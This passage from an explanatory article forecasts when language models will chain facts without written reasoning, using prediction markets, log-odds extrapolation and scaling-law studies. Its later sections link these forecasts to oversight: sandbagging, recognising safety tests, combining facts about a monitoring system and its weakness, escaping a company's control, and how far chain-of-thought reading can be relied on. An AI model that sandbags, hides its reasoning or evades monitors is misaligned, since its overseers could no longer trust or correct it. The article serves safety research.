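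When Greenblatt tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts, with no worked examples. Gemini 3 Pro also got it right every time, but its prompt included 20 worked examples, which the rules probably forbid. On the harder question, Opus 4.5 was never right, while Gemini 3 Pro was right about 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should count as answered. The market price of the easier question rose to 90%. A trader objected that Opus 4.5 did worse on similar questions, so the original question might have been in its training data. Greenblatt replied that some questions in any set are easier than others.

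The prediction failed on the questions Gao chose. But he had also said in the comments that he wanted close to 99% accuracy on similar questions, and that 70% would mean something was wrong. Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% on Greenblatt's set of similar sums. Models can therefore answer the specific questions in a forecast before they have the general ability those questions were meant to represent.

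Other researchers also underestimated the models. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, an interview about experiments such as the one with City 50337, Evans recalls that he asked several alignment researchers beforehand whether models would succeed, and that for most of the results they said no.

### Illustration: when would two-hop accuracy reach 90%?

A straight line through accuracy scores eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. For an accuracy of $p$,

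$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

GPT-4, from March 2023, answered 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, answered 60%. In log-odds, accuracy rose from −2.23 to 0.41, or about one unit a year. At that pace, models would gain the further 1.79 units needed to reach 90% accuracy (2.20 in log-odds) in September 2027.

This is only an illustration, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The points also come from different companies' models, which differ in size, training text and much else. The table repeats the calculation with other pairs of scores from the same research.

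| Scores used | Rise in log-odds per year | Date of 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | September 2027 |
| GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro without filler tokens | 0.78 | Late 2028 |
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 | 0.66 | Late 2029 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2.41 | August 2026 |
| The same two models on better-known facts | 0.08 | About 2051 |

Using only Anthropic's models would give no date, since Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4. The forecast in the last row, where Gemini 3 Pro leads by only one point, is absurd, but it comes from the same method as the first row's. A score for GPT-6 Astra on the full set would narrow the range more than any further calculation with these numbers.

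The method also assumes that accuracy can approach 100%. If some questions need a fact that no model recalls reliably in the middle of a forward pass, progress will slow before accuracy gets that high.

### Illustration: from two hops to four

Forecasters also can't always predict a model's score on long chains from its score on short ones by assuming that every link is equally reliable and multiplying the success rates. With 60% per link, this rule fitted Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score well but predicted 22% on four hops, where the model scored close to chance.

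A newer dataset shows the same failure. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed any chain whose non-adjacent items were directly linked in the database. They tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it knew. Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. A four-hop question requires joining facts three times, so if each join succeeded 64% of the time, accuracy would be 26%. None of the three models scored above 12% on four-hop questions.

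One possible explanation is that longer chains contain facts that are harder to recall. To rule this out, we can look at Kimi's results when Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, with invented names and 16 decoy chains.

| Facts in the chain | Accuracy | Compared with one fact fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | |
| 4 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 72% |
| 6 | 29% | 50% |

If every link were equally reliable, the last column would stay the same. But each added fact reduces accuracy by a larger proportion than the one before, even though the model doesn't have to recall anything. Under the simple rule, a model that answers 90% of two-hop questions should answer 73% of four-hop ones, and these results suggest the real figure would be lower.

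However, the point at which the rule stops holding can change. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered a few questions that required four or five hops, so four hops is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Researchers can't predict such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps in performance come from how researchers score the answers.

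Suppose a model must get all five tokens of a name right. In three invented models of increasing size, the chance of getting each token right is 50%, 70% and 90%, so the chance of getting the whole name right is 3%, 17% and 59%. The underlying skill improves by the same amount each time, but the score rises much more in the second step than in the first. Chained facts can produce the same effect. If the success rate per link rose steadily from 60% to 90%, four-hop accuracy would rise from 22% to 73% under the simple rule, with the biggest gains at the end.

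A finer measure, such as log-probability, doesn't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two large multiple-choice exams, measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and a score based on squared errors. All three improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that the jumps disappear under other measures, citing tasks on modular arithmetic and the periodic table.

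So forecasters should use a continuous measure whenever a model allows it, but should not assume that a smooth curve will stay smooth.

### Most single tasks do not scale predictably

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, so one might hope to predict an ability from it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a simple relationship between a model's loss $x$ and its score $y$, such as

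$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that a forecaster estimates from small models. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small changes to an experiment could also change whether a clear trend appears. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down with scale in one project and followed a smooth curve in another, possibly because the projects offered different numbers of answer choices. On a reading test, one project showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but Lourie and colleagues found a trend in a project with a wider range of models.

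The reading test is a reason to be cautious about flat results from narrow comparisons, such as those between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects and expect that better methods may make forecasts more reliable. Even so, a forecaster should show that performance on a two-hop test scales predictably before extrapolating the trend.

### When the data or the design changes

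According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on small models, pretraining loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. The data rarely stays the same across generations of commercial models. This matters particularly for chaining, because Karmim and colleagues found that success depended on which people had appeared in combined facts. Two models could have the same average loss but very different amounts of training on the facts in a test.

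Redwood Research estimated how long people need for the tasks that models can complete with 50% reliability without a chain of thought. Across models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.5, released in 2026, this time doubled every 373 days and reached about three minutes. If the trend continued, the time would reach roughly 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. However, a change in model design could break the trend, even though it has lasted seven years.

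GPT-6 Astra, with an estimated 30 minutes on competition mathematics, may already have passed the 2030 figure. Redwood's 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, and even at 167 days, going from 3 to 30 minutes would take a year and a half. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different tasks, but a trend based on earlier models could not have accounted for Astra's looped design.

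The interval was already wide at the start. When the central estimate reaches 25 minutes, the range runs from a little under 10 minutes at the slow end to nearly six hours at the fast end. The two ends have very different implications for how far someone can rely on reading a model's chain of thought.

### Flat lines

When smaller models all score about the same, their scores show no trend to extrapolate to larger ones. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. In one family of models, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, but the model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%. In another family, a standard forecast based on the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for the largest, which scored 12%.

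Their remedy is to make the test easier by adjustable amounts. For instance, they put part of a worked solution in the prompt, so that even small models get some answers right. They then fit a single curve to model size and the amount of help together. In its simplest form this is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, $H$ is the amount of help, and the $\beta$s are constants. Setting $H$ to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Across several model families and three difficult tests, this reduced the typical error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

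Researchers could try the same approach with chained facts, for example by asking what year someone was born and giving the decade, or a short list of years that includes the right one. It would be riskier with reversed facts. If the hint were the first few letters of a name, a larger model might guess the rest better without having learned the reverse link, and the curve would still slope upwards. Comparing the right name with a wrong one that fits the same hint would help to detect this.

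Performance that stays flat as models grow can also start to improve without warning. The smaller models in *Physics of Language Models* gave no basis for predicting that transformers with 8 billion parameters would begin to combine two facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* also tested several mixed designs, other prompts and other kinds of question, but none made the ability reliable.

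The flat trend for reversed facts is stronger evidence than most because the probability of the correct name stayed level too, whereas in the mathematics example only accuracy was flat. This makes it less likely that larger models are making progress that accuracy doesn't show, though performance could still change suddenly in models far larger than those tested.

### What continued trends would mean

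The forecasts vary with the kind of knowledge a model would have to act on. Each holds only if the present trend continues.

If these trends continue, models would combine most pairs of well-connected facts from pretraining without writing anything down. They may already do so when the facts are closely related, since the best models scored 80% in 2025 when a country linked the two facts. The 2027 date applies to pairs as unrelated as Tesla and radon, which a model planning something harmful would seldom need to combine.

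Redwood Research thinks that three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex, long-term plans to gain power. The person who tested GPT-6 Astra similarly guessed that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) might take up to three hops, while escaping from a company's control would take a great many. If these guesses are roughly right, written reasoning is already an unreliable guide to simple decisions but could remain useful for complex ones for some time.

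These forecasts would be too low for a model that also has relevant documents in its prompt. Detkov and colleagues tested models on six-hop questions about real facts that the models could recall. Accuracy was between 36% and 71% when the facts were also in the prompt, and between 2% and 6% when the models relied on memory alone.

If these trends continue, a model would be able to state a newly taught fact but often fail to use it in a further step. Shi measured a rise from 30% to 38% between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Extending that rise on the log-odds scale would give 90% at about 2.5 trillion parameters. But with 213 questions, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 9 points, so the true slope could be zero.

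How quickly accuracy rises with scale also depends on how the model learns the fact. When Shi used CaKE, a method that adds practice questions written by another model, accuracy rose from 27% in the smaller model to 42% in the larger one. CaKE was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the smaller model and slightly better in the larger one. With Shi's own method, the larger model reached 78%, compared with 61% when it combined facts it already knew. A developer who adopted a method like this could make the forecast wrong without making the model any larger.

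Balesni and colleagues found that models performed at chance when combining two invented facts taught separately, so these results show no trend to extrapolate. If performance stayed at chance in larger models, a model that learned about a new monitoring system from one document and about its weakness from another would need to write out the connection. This forecast applies only to combining separate facts. A model can still act on a single description that it has read in enough different forms, as the experiments with false facts about baking showed.

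If these trends continued, models would still be unable to use a fact in the direction opposite to the one they learned. This could make it harder for them to recognise tests. Suppose every document about a safety test gives its name and then describes its questions. A model that meets one of the questions has to go from the description to the name, which is the reverse direction. It would do no better than chance at naming the test, so it could not recall anything else it had learned under that name.

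If the forecast holds, a published benchmark would still have little protection, because people describe it in many ways. A test that only a few documents mention might have some protection, unless developers train models on text in both orders or have them fill in hidden words.

### Growth or a limit?

Greenblatt expects models to keep getting better at multi-hop reasoning without writing out the steps, mainly because they have been improving. Redwood Research is more cautious and presents its figures for 2030 as what would happen if the trend continued. So far, GPT-6 Astra's results support the expectation of growth, and the growth may be even greater than expected.

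Detkov and colleagues, however, describe the steep fall in accuracy on longer chains as a fundamental limitation of current models. They tested 15 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on another task in which the prompt listed the connections in a network of 50 to 60 points. The three models they report in detail could almost always name a point next to a given one, but could name a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 followed the same pattern. Because the pattern held across a more than three-thousand-fold range in size, it is hard to argue that slightly larger models of the same kind would solve the problem.

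There is also a theoretical argument, which Quanta Magazine reported in January 2025. A team led by the computer scientist Binghui Peng studied questions such as when Chopin's father was born. The team found that, for a transformer with a single layer, the complexity of the layer is linked to the number of bits needed to represent the questions. This result does not directly limit modern models, which have dozens of layers, but their number of layers does cap the steps they can take in sequence.

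A trader on Gao's market cited research showing that adding depth has diminishing returns when models combine what they have learned. Someone replied that the research had kept the training data fixed. Progress could also level off after a few hops, even in a network with enough layers, because pretraining may rarely reward a model for looking up four unrelated facts at once.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the evidence for a limit comes from ordinary transformers and the most striking evidence of growth comes from a looped one. Four-hop questions about unrelated facts could distinguish between the two views. If ordinary transformers trained on more and better text start to answer them reliably, the limit was mostly due to training. If only looped models do, forecasts will depend less on the size of the next models than on how many times they pass information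 through their layers.
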